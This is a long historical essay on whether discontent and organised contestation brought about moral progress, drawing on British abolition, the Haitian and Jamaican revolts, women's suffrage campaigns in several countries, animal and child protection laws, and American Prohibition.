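In one colony, the slaves' discontent with their own condition was enough to end slavery. In August 1791 slaves rose up in Saint-Domingue, the French sugar colony that is now Haiti. Two years later French officials there, who needed the rebels' help in a war against Spain and Britain, declared them free. Napoleon restored slavery in the French empire in 1802 and sent an army to retake control of the colony. The former slaves and their allies defeated it, and in 1804 they declared independence. This is the best example of what Anderson has in mind, because the people who suffered the wrong ended it themselves. Divisions among their rulers helped some of them, but they did not have to wait for a comfortable majority in France to recognize that slavery was wrong.

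The upheavals in France and its colonies probably delayed abolition in Britain at first. The execution of Louis XVI and the war with France frightened conservatives into opposing reform of any kind, and once the French had abolished slavery, abolition looked like a revolutionary idea. The government banned meetings of more than fifty people. The Commons narrowly rejected abolition bills in six different years between 1795 and 1805. Napoleon's restoration of slavery then helped the abolitionists, who could present their cause as proof that Britain was morally better than France. The prime minister, William Pitt, died in January 1806, and a coalition more favourable to abolition took office. It banned part of the slave trade that year and the rest in 1807.

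The Act came fifteen years after the largest wave of petitions. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the petitions had put abolition permanently on Parliament's agenda, and that conservatives eventually conceded it because it threatened their interests less than giving more people the vote would. If they are right, contestation was one reason for the Act, but its timing depended more on the war and the death of a prime minister.

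### Revolt in Jamaica and the Act of 1833

Abolitionists had hoped that planters who could no longer buy new slaves would treat their existing slaves better, and that slavery would gradually decline. Neither happened, and in 1823 they began a second campaign, this one to free the slaves. By 1831 the national Anti-Slavery Society was working with 1,300 local societies.

At the end of that year slaves in Jamaica went on strike. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had organised them to refuse to go back to work after the Christmas holiday unless they were paid wages. The strike turned into a revolt by tens of thousands of people. Planter-led militias killed hundreds of black Jamaicans, burned Methodist and Baptist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries. These reprisals disgusted much of the British public. Dissenters now wanted to defend their fellow believers as well as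 pitying the slaves. In Parliament, Wilberforce's successor Thomas Buxton warned that there would be civil war in the colonies unless slavery ended.

Meanwhile, many people in Britain were angry about things other than slavery. The country had a depression from 1829 to 1831 and two poor harvests, and rural riots spread across the south of England. After large-scale rioting over the House of Lords' resistance to electoral reform, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act of 1832. It gave many middle-class men the vote, and Dissenters now made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. Anti-slavery societies asked candidates to pledge support for emancipation, and voters elected between 140 and 200 who had done so. Kaufmann and Pape think this shift in political power was the most important cause of emancipation. If they are right, English discontent about food, wages and voting rights helped to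 free the slaves in Jamaica.

In May 1833 abolitionists sent Parliament 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. More than three hundred delegates marched to Downing Street. The Act that Parliament passed that year gave the slave owners £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing. It also required most of the slaves to go on working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices". The apprentices were no more willing to work under coercion than they had been as slaves, and their masters treated them no better. After another round of meetings and petitions, the government ended apprenticeship in August 1838.

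Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland that same year and became a leading American abolitionist, later considered how much the West Indian slaves had contributed to their own emancipation. In *West India Emancipation*, a speech of 1857, he conceded that the British government had acted mainly from philanthropy. But he argued that Wilberforce had shown only that slavery was wrong, while the slaves had shown by rebelling that it was dangerous. Their discontent was well known in England, and Douglass thought it had helped to form the public opinion that freed them.

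The same speech contains two of Douglass's most famous lines, "If there is no struggle there is no progress" and "Power concedes nothing without a demand". They are much stronger than his account of the West Indies, in which he says only that the slaves deserve a share of the credit. Part of the explanation is that he wanted to stir his listeners to action, and a friend had objected that black Americans should themselves do something worth celebrating instead of celebrating what white people had done.

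Douglass also claimed that Virginia had never been closer to emancipation than when Nat Turner led a slave revolt there in August 1831. He may have been right, but emancipation was still not very close. Virginia's legislature debated it the following winter, rejected it and passed harsher laws against black people. The authorities in Cuba also responded to a revolt in 1844 with harsh repression. The Jamaican revolt took place only four months after Turner's, and the difference in outcome probably had much to do with who was deciding whether to end slavery. Slaveholders were powerful in Virginia's legislature, whereas the planters and West India merchants had between twelve and nineteen firm supporters in the House of Commons in 1833. A revolt could help persuade legislators that slavery was too dangerous to keep, but it helped most when few of them owned slaves and an abolition campaign was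 already under way.

### Keeping slaves contented

Anderson cites the steady stream of escapes against American slaveholders' claim that their slaves were happy. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845), Douglass describes how masters tried to produce contentment during the slaves' holidays between Christmas and New Year. Masters liked slaves to spend the time drinking and bet on which of them could drink the most. They looked down on any slave who spent the week working for himself.

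Douglass thought the holidays had two purposes. They were "safety-valves" that carried off the spirit of rebellion, and he had no doubt that abolishing them would cause an immediate insurrection. They also gave slaves a taste of freedom that made them sick of it. After a week of drunkenness, many felt that liberty was hardly better than slavery and went back to the fields almost with relief. He compared this to a master who caught a slave stealing molasses and made him eat it until he could not bear to hear it mentioned.

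Better treatment strengthened Douglass's own desire for freedom. Edward Covey, a farmer with a reputation for breaking slaves, whipped him and barely gave him time to eat. William Freeland, for whom he worked next, gave him enough food, time to eat it and good tools, and never hit him. While working for Freeland, Douglass began planning an escape with several friends. Later, as a skilled worker in the Baltimore shipyards, he found that every improvement in his condition had this effect, and he concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one".

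Douglass wrote that at his first shipyard, where some seventy-five men ordered him about, he was too busy staying alive to think about liberty. Once he had a trade and some idle hours, he thought about it constantly. Kindness could also draw his attention to the injustice. When he handed over six dollars in wages, his master Hugh Auld would sometimes give him six cents back to encourage him, which Douglass took as an admission that the whole sum was his. Hugh's brother Thomas, who legally owned Douglass, seems to have understood the problem, and advised him to make no plans for the future and to rely on Thomas for happiness.

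The rum, rest and small change that masters gave slaves are some of the closest historical evidence about using satisfaction to prevent revolt, but the masters never tried to satisfy the slaves' most important want, which was to be free. Douglass's experience suggests that meeting someone's lesser wants can leave him with more energy to pursue the main one. It is not evidence of what happens when people have nothing left to want for themselves.

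Douglass was also an unusual witness. A slave who had settled for a kind master was unlikely to write a book, and an anti-slavery office published this one, with a preface by the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison declaring that "a happy slave is an extinct man". Douglass acknowledged that others reacted differently, and that most of the slaves he knew spent the holidays much as their masters wished. This may not have prevented revolts, because holidays also gave slaves a chance to meet and travel. Sharpe's strike began at the end of one holiday, and Douglass and his friends had planned to escape just before another.

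In 1857 Frederick Douglass complained of the "stolid contentment" and "listless indifference" of many free black people in the United States. They were legally free but faced discrimination everywhere, so they can hardly have been quiet because they had what they wanted. Some may have been tired or afraid, and others may have stopped wanting what they could not get. Douglass believed that rulers impose exactly as much injustice as people will quietly put up with. If he was right, a government that took silence as a sign of satisfaction would impose the most injustice on the people with the least hope.

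### Did abolition serve British interests?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were in decline and that abolition helped British capitalism advance. On this view, the petitioners succeeded because economic interests already favoured abolition.

The historian Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that slavery was thriving when Parliament attacked it. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. Brown agrees that the movement began at the height of the trade. Kaufmann and Pape, who use some of Drescher's figures, regard the decline theory as discredited. The theory does fail to explain the 1807 Act, but the case against it is weaker for 1833, because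 by then the British colonies were losing ground to competitors who could still import slaves.

Abolition was also expensive. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against slavery, which included trying to stop other countries' slave trading, cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. Naval, diplomatic and legal spending came to only 0.05 per cent of national income. The two largest costs, at about 0.55 per cent each, were lost income from the slave trade and from exports to Britain's West Indian colonies. The total therefore depends heavily on guesses about what would have happened without abolition.

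But people knew that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 the government expected compensation for slave owners to require a 4 per cent tax rise for ten years. Members of Parliament later tried and failed to end the naval patrols against the slave trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan found ideology to be the dominant factor behind votes to keep the patrols.

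The British were willing to lose sailors to stop the slave trade, but they would not keep paying extra for sugar. In 1846 Parliament began to equalise the duties on sugar, so that shoppers could buy cheap sugar from Brazil and Cuba. Production there boomed, and by the late 1840s more than 78,000 slaves a year were leaving West Africa, close to the highest level ever.

Economic change may have contributed to abolition in a way that Williams did not have in mind. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, collected about 12,000 anti-slavery petitions sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. They used coal deposits and medieval water mills to predict where industry would grow, so that they could separate its effect from other local differences. As Britain industrialised, the places predicted to gain industry petitioned more. Only one of the manufacturers in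 Parliament had links to slave ownership, compared with 30 per cent of members with merchant interests and 7 per cent of those with noble titles. Yet merchants were no more hostile to abolition than nobles, which suggests that income from slavery did not decide how members voted. In their speeches, manufacturers talked more than other members about harm and fairness, even when slavery was not the subject. Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that manufacturers expected to profit from abolition. They conclude that industry gave money and influence to people who disliked slavery and had little to lose by ending it.

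Figueroa and Fouka found that support for abolition in a member's constituency did not affect how he voted on it. This complicates Kaufmann and Pape's account, because it is surprising if members were afraid of Dissenting voters. Both could be right, because the votes were about details such as compensation and the terms of apprenticeship. Dissenters may have decided who sat in Parliament without controlling how those members voted on such details.

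The campaign's leading supporters were also getting richer. Kaufmann and Pape describe working-class radicals as the weakest part of the anti-slavery coalition. The radicals' leaders complained that middle-class abolitionists cared more about slaves in the Caribbean than about exploited workers at home. This fits McCarthy and Zald's suggestion that people whose own needs are met have more to give to other people's causes. But the manufacturers had grievances too. Most of them had no vote before 1832, and industrial towns also petitioned for parliamentary reform.

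### What freedom meant to freed people

According to Brown, British abolitionists showed little interest in what the slaves wanted. Nearly all of them expected the slaves to carry on working once freed, but many freed people had different plans.

In Haiti the dispute began before independence. Toussaint Louverture, the revolution's leading general and a former slave, used the army to keep people working on the plantations in return for a share of the crop. He thought the new state needed sugar and coffee to pay for its defence. Most of the workers wanted their own land, and over the following decades small farms replaced many of the plantations. In Jamaica after 1838, many families left the estates for smallholdings, and women especially cut back on field work. Planters tried to keep their workers by charging them rent for the cottages and gardens they had used as slaves. In the American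 South after the Civil War, freed people refused to work in gangs under an overseer. Most failed to get land and became sharecroppers, farming a plot for part of the crop and often falling into debt.

Anderson argues that in all three experiments, freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms than they would have had under the principles of many white abolitionists. This is plausible because the abolitionists' plans often amounted to plantation work with wages. Freed people's gains varied widely, though, and a sharecropper in debt had much less freedom than a Jamaican with her own garden. Louverture's case also supports Anderson's view that power distorts moral judgement, since he had been a slave and still persuaded himself that other former slaves should stay on the plantations.

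The experiments did less to persuade people outside the abolitionist movement. Douglass complained in 1857 that Americans asked only one thing about emancipation in the West Indies, "will it pay?", and that they counted sugar exports while ignoring the marriages, schools and churches. In a letter printed at the front of Douglass's *Narrative*, the abolitionist Wendell Phillips recalled that in 1838 many people had said they were waiting for the results of the West India experiment before joining the movement, but that few of them joined once the results came.

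If the aim was cheap sugar, the sceptics were partly right, because free labour in the British colonies could not produce it as cheaply as slaves could in Cuba and Brazil. But a family that left an estate to grow its own food had chosen to make less sugar. An experiment in living can't settle a dispute between people who want different results from it. By leaving the estates or holding out for better terms, freed people made their own aims count to some extent, whether or not the results convinced anyone in Boston or London.

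### Whether abolition had to happen

Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He rejects the idea, which he attributes to Marx, that advanced economies simply outgrow it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition was far from inevitable. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Brown on its podcast, said many readers had found this argument the most provocative part of the book.

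Haiti abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, so Brown goes too far when he says that no country did. Pennsylvania also passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, and courts in Massachusetts ended slavery there soon afterwards, before the London committee existed. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that slavery would have lasted longer in many places without British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's direct efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the Atlantic slave trade. In 1850 the Royal Navy entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil finally gave in to British pressure.

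If abolition could have failed to happen, something besides economic growth made the difference, but it need not have been discontent. The American Revolution, the Quakers' tolerance of dissenters, Pitt's death and the Jamaican revolt are all candidates. Brown suspects that Britain might still have had an anti-slavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six.

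The way researchers choose a case also limits what they can learn from it. Kaufmann and Pape studied Britain because it had undertaken the most expensive moral action of modern times. This is a good way to find possible causes, but it does not show whether other countries had equally angry religious minorities and did nothing about slavery. Comparing Jamaica and Virginia is more informative because both had revolts in the same year, although they differed in many other ways.

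Haiti shows that slaves could win their freedom without a mass movement of sympathetic outsiders. In Britain, petitions, boycotts or revolts preceded each of the main Acts, so the history does not show whether Parliament would have acted without them.

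## Women's suffrage, animal protection and Prohibition compared

British abolition drew on the discontent of slaves, Dissenters, manufacturers and hungry farm labourers, so it is hard to tell how much each group contributed. The kinds of discontent are easier to separate in other campaigns. Women demanded the vote for themselves, while animals have had to rely on people who were discontented on their behalf. Prohibition shows that a winning cause is not necessarily a good one. Its American supporters were as determined as any abolitionist and won a constitutional amendment, but the country repealed it less than fourteen years after it took effect.

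### How women won the vote in four countries

In 1880 almost no woman could vote in a national election. By 1930 more than thirty countries let women vote on the same terms as men, according to Dawn Langan Teele's *Women & the Vote* (2020).

In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let all adult women vote. According to *Votes for women*, an entry in the New Zealand encyclopedia Te Ara, the driving force was the Women's Christian Temperance Union, an American-founded organisation whose members hoped that women voters would save society from drink. They and other suffragists petitioned Parliament with 9,000 signatures in 1891, 20,000 in 1892 and nearly 32,000 in 1893, equal to almost a quarter of the country's women. Archives New Zealand's *Te Petihana Whakamana Pōti Wāhine* describes how a sympathetic member unrolled the largest petition down the aisle of the debating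 chamber until it hit the end wall. Brewers and hoteliers organised an opposing petition, collecting names by offering free drinks and copying from street directories.

The lower house passed a suffrage bill in each of those years, and the upper house rejected the first two. In 1893 the premier, Richard Seddon, lobbied the upper house to reject the third. Two councillors switched sides to embarrass him, and the bill passed by 20 votes to 18. Seddon's blunder explains why women won the vote in 1893 rather than a year or two later, but not why the lower house kept passing suffrage bills.

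In the United States the best-known campaigners lived in the East, but women in the West voted first. According to Helton's *Woman Suffrage in the West*, many western territories considered women's suffrage when they set up their governments, and most of them approved it. New York was the home of Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony, but its legislature rejected every appeal from 1876 to 1913. Ulrich (2020), in *Woman Suffrage West to East*, adds that by 1915 no state east of the Mississippi had given women full voting rights. That year, after two years of suffrage parades in Boston, the men of Massachusetts rejected women's suffrage by almost 325,000 votes to about 133,000, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Should Women Protest in the Street?* Five years later the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote nationwide, though many black women in the South could not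 use it until the 1960s.

Swiss women waited longest for the vote. The Swiss Parliament's chronology begins in 1868, when women in Zurich asked for the vote and the canton refused. In 1928 activists rolled a giant model snail through Bern, a parade described in National Geographic's *Non! Nein! No! A Country That Wouldn’t Let Women Vote Till 1971* (2016). A petition the following year had 249,237 signatures, about a third of them from men, but achieved nothing. In the 1950s the government wanted to make women do civil-protection service. Women's organisations asked how it could impose new duties on people without a vote, and the government put women's suffrage to a referendum in 1959. Two-thirds of the men who voted rejected it. In 1968 the government considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights without its clause on women's political rights. Women's associations held large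 protests, and men approved women's suffrage in a second referendum in 1971. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of cantonal elections until a federal court overruled it in 1990.

The more obvious difference between New Zealand and Switzerland is who had to agree to women's suffrage. In New Zealand a few dozen legislators could decide, and two of them voted for it out of spite. In Switzerland, ending men's monopoly on the vote required a majority of the men who voted and a majority of the cantons. Nothing suggests that Swiss women were far more content than women in New Zealand. Teele reports that some scholars blame the delay in Switzerland and France partly on suffragists who were too cautious to hold rallies and marches. This may be part of the explanation, but New Zealand's petitioners were not especially rowdy either.

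### What politicians stood to gain

Teele sorts countries by how women got the vote. In 15 per cent, women and men got it at the same time, and in 28 per cent a colonial power or a conqueror imposed it. Another 14 per cent are hybrids, such as countries that let some men vote early on and then adopted universal suffrage after a dictatorship. Her explanation is about the largest group, the roughly 44 per cent of countries where women gained the vote gradually, after some or all men had it.

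Male politicians in these countries had won office under the existing rules, so giving millions of women the vote was a risk for them. Teele argues that they took it when they faced serious competition and thought that women would mostly support their party. A suffrage movement gave politicians some idea of how women would vote, and it offered them an organisation that could later bring those women to the polls.

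This account explains some things that changing beliefs do not. Legislatures sometimes rejected women's suffrage one year and accepted it the next. Few members can have changed their minds about women in that time, but an election may have come closer, as it had for the Liberals in Québec in 1939. Conservatives were also as willing as anyone else to grant women the vote. Teele finds that left-wing, centrist and right-wing leaders presided over the reform about equally often in thirty-two countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia. Chilean conservatives expected the Catholic Church to deliver women's votes to them. Parties that could not avoid reform often limited it to the women they feared least, which is why Norway began in 1907 with women who owned property.

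In Britain, the governing Liberals expected reform to hurt them. *Ordinary Democratization* (Teele 2014) describes how the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, led by Millicent Fawcett, responded by making a deal with a rival party. Many of these suffragists were Liberals themselves, but they had grown tired of years of ineffective rallies and leaflets. In 1912 the Union persuaded the young Labour Party to commit itself to votes for women. In return, it gave Labour money and campaign workers to fight Liberals in by-elections, which gave the women leverage even though they had no votes to withhold.

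The United States also fits the pattern, according to Teele's *Remember the Ladies*. This study of state politics argues that suffragists succeeded where they had built a broad coalition of women and the parties in the legislature were competing closely. The theory works less well where ordinary men decided the matter in a referendum, as in Switzerland, because these voters had no seats to lose and no campaigns to fund.

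Some feminists did not want the vote yet. Amanda Labarca, a leading Chilean feminist, worried in 1922 that women would vote as their priests told them and so strengthen the clerical party. Teele thinks that many educated women in unequal countries made a similar calculation and cared more about their class, or their preferred form of government, than about voting. They were discontented with the position of women, but they expected women's suffrage to make other things worse.

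Some countries gave women the vote without a large suffrage movement of their own. Teele gives Turkey as an example. Where an occupying army or a colonial government imposed women's suffrage, local women may not have organised at all. Every new constitution since 1950 that lets men vote has let women vote on the same terms. By then campaigners in other countries had made votes for women normal, and later governments could copy the policy. So even if contestation was necessary somewhere, a country could benefit from it without having any of its own.

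### Militancy and the First World War

The suffragettes of Britain's Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), led by Emmeline Pankhurst and her daughter Christabel, went much further than petitions. They broke windows, burned buildings and planted bombs. Fern Riddell, a historian interviewed in *How the battle for female suffrage in Britain was won* (Adams, Bush and colleagues), counts 52 attacks, including 29 bombs, in a single month at the height of the campaign. The suffragettes stopped their attacks when war broke out in 1914. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to women over thirty who met a property qualification.

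Riddell and June Purvis, another of the four, think the government acted partly because it feared that the violence would start again. Purvis (2019), in *Did militancy help or hinder the granting of women's suffrage in Britain?*, also stresses that militancy covered a wide range of conduct, much of it legal. Julia Bush thinks the violence made it impossible for the pre-war government to give way, and that the war rescued the militants from this deadlock. Jad Adams's view is between these. He describes the public's disgust when a suffragette slashed a Velázquez in the National Gallery, but he also thinks the violence kept women's suffrage on the political agenda when Ireland, strikes and German rearmament might have displaced it.

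Militancy probably doesn't deserve most of the credit for women's suffrage in Britain. The House of Commons had a majority for women's suffrage by 1897, before the WSPU existed. Several bills passed votes there before the war, but suffragists lacked a government willing to find time for one. The historian Robert Tombs points out that women in Austria, Germany, Poland, Sweden and several other European countries got the vote at about the same time as women in Britain. None of those countries had a bombing campaign like the WSPU's.

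However, the militants may have made the moderates more successful. In her 2020 essay, Teele suggests that politicians and newspapers were more willing to listen to respectable suffragists when the alternative was Mrs Pankhurst. Susan Pedersen, writing in the London Review of Books, adds that the militants' energy and sense of theatre galvanised the older organisations. In the summer of 1913, law-abiding suffragists from all over Britain marched to London in a six-week pilgrimage. Both effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same campaign without its militants.

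The 1918 Act excluded women under thirty, who had done much of the work in the munitions factories. This counts against the popular alternative explanation that women earned the vote by their war work. Bush says that politicians included older women partly because they expected them to vote conservatively and steady the new mass electorate. Teele (2015), in *Militancy shines on the big screen*, notes that American women after the Civil War and French women after the First World War argued for the vote on the basis of their wartime service without success, while women in several neutral countries won the vote without such service.

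The war did create an opportunity, because Parliament had to rewrite the old registration rules, under which soldiers returning from the front could not have registered. The wartime coalition had also brought Labour into the cabinet for the first time. Its representative, Arthur Henderson, had helped design the deal with the suffragists. He lobbied for the new law to include women and threatened to resign if it didn't. I would not attribute the Act to his threat alone, and Bush thinks that a century of democratisation would have reached women eventually. But the sequence of events shows how the peaceful campaign influenced the Act, whereas the case for the militant campaign's influence rests mainly on the claim that ministers were afraid.

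The suffragists who financed Labour by-election campaigns were trying to make Liberals lose their seats. This counts as contestation only in a loose sense, since it is ordinary party politics and very different from the mass disruption Anderson has in mind.

### Women who did not want the vote

Women also organised against women's suffrage. In Massachusetts, thirteen upper-class Boston women formed a committee in 1882 and had male allies read their petitions to legislators because they thought public speaking improper. By 1915 their association had more than 35,000 members, according to the National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts*. In Britain, the novelist Mary Ward led the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League from 1908, according to UK Parliament's *Anti-suffragists*. The explorer Gertrude Bell was its honorary secretary.

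Not all opponents of women's suffrage argued that women were inferior. In her 1889 article *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage*, Ward held that women's normal experience could never equip them to judge foreign and colonial policy as men could, but she also argued that women would lose their own dignity and mission by copying men. Other opponents thought women did more good through charities and family influence. In the first issue of *The Anti-Suffrage Review* (1908), the committee of the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League said it believed that most women did not want a vote and that forcing one on them would be "a great injustice".

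It is hard to say whether most women felt this way. Purvis reports an estimate that nearly half a million British women signed petitions against the vote before 1914, when the National Union had about 50,000 members and the WSPU 5,000 or fewer. The comparison overstates the opponents' relative support, because belonging to a movement takes more time and money than signing a petition. Bush says that both sides ran crude opinion polls that supported their own case. She suspects that a silent majority cared less about the issue than campaigners did and sometimes changed its mind.

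A vote in Massachusetts in 1895 shows how easily such silence can mislead. The state held a non-binding referendum on whether women should vote in town and city elections, and let women who were registered for school elections take part. Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* lists 187,837 votes against and 109,174 in favour. Few women took part, but those who did voted overwhelmingly in favour. Women opposed to the change had told others to stay at home, and had announced that silence would mean "opposition or indifference". They then cited the low turnout as proof that women were not interested. Some of the women who stayed at home were no doubt uninterested, but others may have seen little point in a non-binding vote.

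John Stuart Mill had already replied to the argument that women consented to their position in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He first said that many women plainly did not consent, since they had published protests and thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote. Nobody could know how many others silently agreed with them. Women had learned that such wishes were improper, and complaining about a husband often led to worse treatment, because even a wife who had proved her case in court went back to living under his physical power. Mill describes a good deal of what is now called preference falsification, in which people hide their real opinions because of social pressure.

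He then explains why it was not surprising that women asked for little. Subject people usually complain about abuses of power before they challenge the power itself. The first commoners in Parliament, for example, wanted relief from arbitrary taxes and did not think of choosing ministers. Women also lived apart from one another, each in close contact with the man who had power over her and with every reason to please him. Mill describes them as in "a chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined".

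Mill argues that men wanted affection from women as well as obedience, "not a forced slave but a willing one", so they used education to teach girls that a woman's nature is to submit and live for others. If every young serf had grown up hoping above all to win some lord's personal favour, and had been shut out of every other ambition, he thinks nearly everyone would have taken the difference between lords and serfs for a fact of human nature. On this view, many women had formed adaptive preferences rather than hiding discontent.

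This reply can be used to explain away any contented woman, much as Marcuse's false needs can be used to explain away any contented worker. It also sounds condescending when applied to Gertrude Bell, who had not led a life of submission. Swissinfo's *Getting the vote* offers a simpler explanation for many of the Swiss opponents, who were well off, could afford domestic help and had an interest in keeping things as they were. But Mill's theory is easier to test than Marcuse's, because Mill names pressures that a society can remove and implies that women's opinions would change once those pressures were gone.

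Later events give him some support. In New Zealand, fewer than 32,000 women signed petitions for the vote in 1893, but 109,461, about 80 per cent of those eligible, enrolled within six weeks of getting it. So most of the women who enrolled had not petitioned for it. Rosmarie Köppel-Küng, who joined the Swiss League of Women against Women's Suffrage in the late 1950s, said more than fifty years later that she would now be in favour. Such changes of mind are not conclusive, since people may adapt to a new rule just as they had adapted to the old one. A former opponent who voted in Massachusetts in 1920 explained, "I didn't believe in suffrage, but it's come", which suggests resignation more than a change of mind.

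If the League was right about what most women wanted in 1908, satisfying those wants would have meant denying women the vote. Suffragists succeeded even though many of the women they spoke for were indifferent or opposed. This suggests that moral progress can happen even when many people are content, provided that a minority remains dissatisfied and free to organise.

People who resent their own exclusion do not always object to the exclusion of others. Adams quotes Fawcett's complaint that Maori women in New Zealand had more power over the empire's future than women in England did. Fawcett asked why Maori women should be in a superior position. Those who cannot campaign at all, such as animals, need supporters whose sympathy extends beyond their own group.

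### Animals, children and future people

Anderson claims that moral progress requires the oppressed to take part in a struggle. Animals, small children and people who are not yet born cannot do this, yet the law protects all of them to some extent. If these protections are moral progress, and few people would deny that they are, her claim is false.

Early animal law suggests that her claim is false, because the animals contributed to it only by visibly suffering. Parliament rejected bills against bull-baiting in 1800 and 1802. In 1822 Richard Martin, an Irish landowner, got Parliament to pass an act against the cruel treatment of horses, cattle and sheep. Two years later he and others, including the abolitionists Wilberforce and Buxton, founded the society that became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. The society paid inspectors to bring offenders to court. An act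 of 1835 extended protection to dogs and other domestic animals and banned bull-baiting and cockfighting.

Animals also resist. Horses kick, and cattle sometimes jump out of lorries on the way to slaughter. Anderson takes a slave's broken tools as a sign of refusal, and an ox's refusal to get up may similarly be evidence that something is wrong. But an owner can beat or replace a stubborn ox, and oxen do not coordinate. Animals' resistance can show sympathetic people that they suffer, but it does not put pressure on anyone else.

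The people who made the reform also gave up little, since most members of Parliament did not drive carts or bait bulls. William Windham, who opposed the early bills, accused their supporters of suppressing the amusements of the poor while the rich went on hunting. Fox hunting with hounds remained legal in England until 2005. This fits a modest version of Anderson's view, since powerful people recognised cruelty more easily in those of lower rank than in themselves.

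Farming is a harder test because nearly everyone who eats meat, eggs or dairy benefits from it. In 1964 Ruth Harrison, a British Quaker, published *Animal Machines*, an exposé of intensive farms, and the British government set up an inquiry in response. In 1999 the European Union agreed to ban barren battery cages for hens from 2012, though farmers could still use larger cages with perches and nests. Campaigners have improved the lives of many hens, but meat production has still grown greatly, and people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. Campaigners also mostly ask for kinder treatment, much as white abolitionists dwelt on cruelty while black abolitionists demanded rights. Hens might demand more than better cages, though it is hard to know what they would ask for.

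Child-labour law is a weaker counterexample to Anderson than it looks. It began with a powerful man correcting his own practice, without any campaign by the victims. Robert Peel, a mill owner and father of the later prime minister, employed many pauper apprentices, and in 1802 he persuaded Parliament to limit such apprentices to twelve hours of work a day. But the act relied on unpaid local visitors, and mill owners widely ignored it.

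The Factory Act of 1833 was a stronger law and followed a much louder campaign. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a land agent and abolitionist, wrote to a Leeds newspaper about "Yorkshire slavery", meaning children working thirteen hours a day in local mills while their neighbours petitioned for the slaves in the West Indies. Adult textile workers formed committees to demand a ten-hour day. They cared about the children, who were often their own, but they also expected a ten-hour limit for children to force the mills to stop for everyone. The Act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and provided for inspectors. It disappointed the adult workers because employers could use children in relays and keep the machines running.

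Older children sometimes protested too. Factory children marched through Leeds in 1833, though adults had organised them. In 1903 the American union organiser Mary "Mother" Jones led a group of striking child mill workers from Philadelphia to Theodore Roosevelt's summer home, where he declined to see them. Child workers had some leverage because a mill cannot run if its workers stay out, but infants had none, and in cases of cruelty at home someone outside the home had to act first. The first American society to protect children from cruelty grew out of an 1874 case in New York, in which a church worker trying to rescue a beaten girl asked the head of the city's animal-protection society for help.

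Children also pose a problem for the view that we should go by what people currently want. Congress passed a law against child labour in 1916, and Roland Dagenhart, a North Carolina mill worker, sued so that his two sons could keep their jobs. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918. A few years later one of the sons, Reuben, told a reporter that he would have been better off if his father had lost the case, because he had grown up undersized and without an education.

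People who do not yet exist cannot show that they are unhappy. Laws against pollution and ozone depletion will benefit them, but most of those who demanded these laws also wanted clean air and healthy skin for themselves. It is difficult to find a reform that required large sacrifices and was made only for distant generations. Under a 2015 law, Wales has a commissioner for future generations and can require public bodies to consider them, but doing so need not involve giving up very much.

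So the discontent of conscience constituents can be enough to produce moral progress. Anderson's claim that the victims must take part is false as a general rule, but reforms without them tend to be weaker, it seems, and weakest where the reformers' own comforts are at stake. This is moderately good news for a world of satisfied people. Wilberforce had money, friends and a seat in Parliament, and was still dissatisfied with how carters treated horses. People who have everything they want for themselves can still be discontented on behalf of others, although nothing guarantees that they will be.

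### Prohibition and eugenics

Many Americans who wanted votes for women also wanted to ban alcohol, partly because a drunken husband could spend the family's money and beat his wife, who often had little legal protection. In the winter of 1873–74 thousands of women, mostly in Ohio and neighbouring states, prayed and sang hymns in saloons until the owners agreed to close. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union grew out of these protests. Frederick Douglass, who had watched masters use drink to keep slaves quiet, also supported temperance.

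The temperance movement also drew on less attractive kinds of discontent. Many native-born Protestants disliked the Catholic immigrants who drank in city saloons. Gusfield based his idea of the symbolic crusade on this movement, which he thought defended the prestige of an old rural middle class.

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in the 1890s, turned these grievances into laws. It supported Republicans and Democrats, including some who drank, based only on how they would vote on alcohol. The British suffragists' deal with Labour worked on the same principle, but on a far smaller scale. A disciplined minority could decide close elections. The income tax, introduced in 1913, made the government less dependent on taxing liquor, and the war with Germany made it easy to attack brewers with German names. Congress passed the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917, the states ratified it by January 1919, and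 Prohibition began a year later.

People drank considerably less at first, and deaths from liver disease fell. But smugglers and illegal bars replaced the legal trade, gangs fought over it, and police took bribes. In 1929 Pauline Sabin, a wealthy Republican who had once supported Prohibition, founded a women's organisation to campaign for repeal. Like the early women's temperance campaigners, its members said they were protecting their homes and children. The Depression then made the jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol more attractive. In December 1933 the country repealed the amendment, the only one it has ever repealed.

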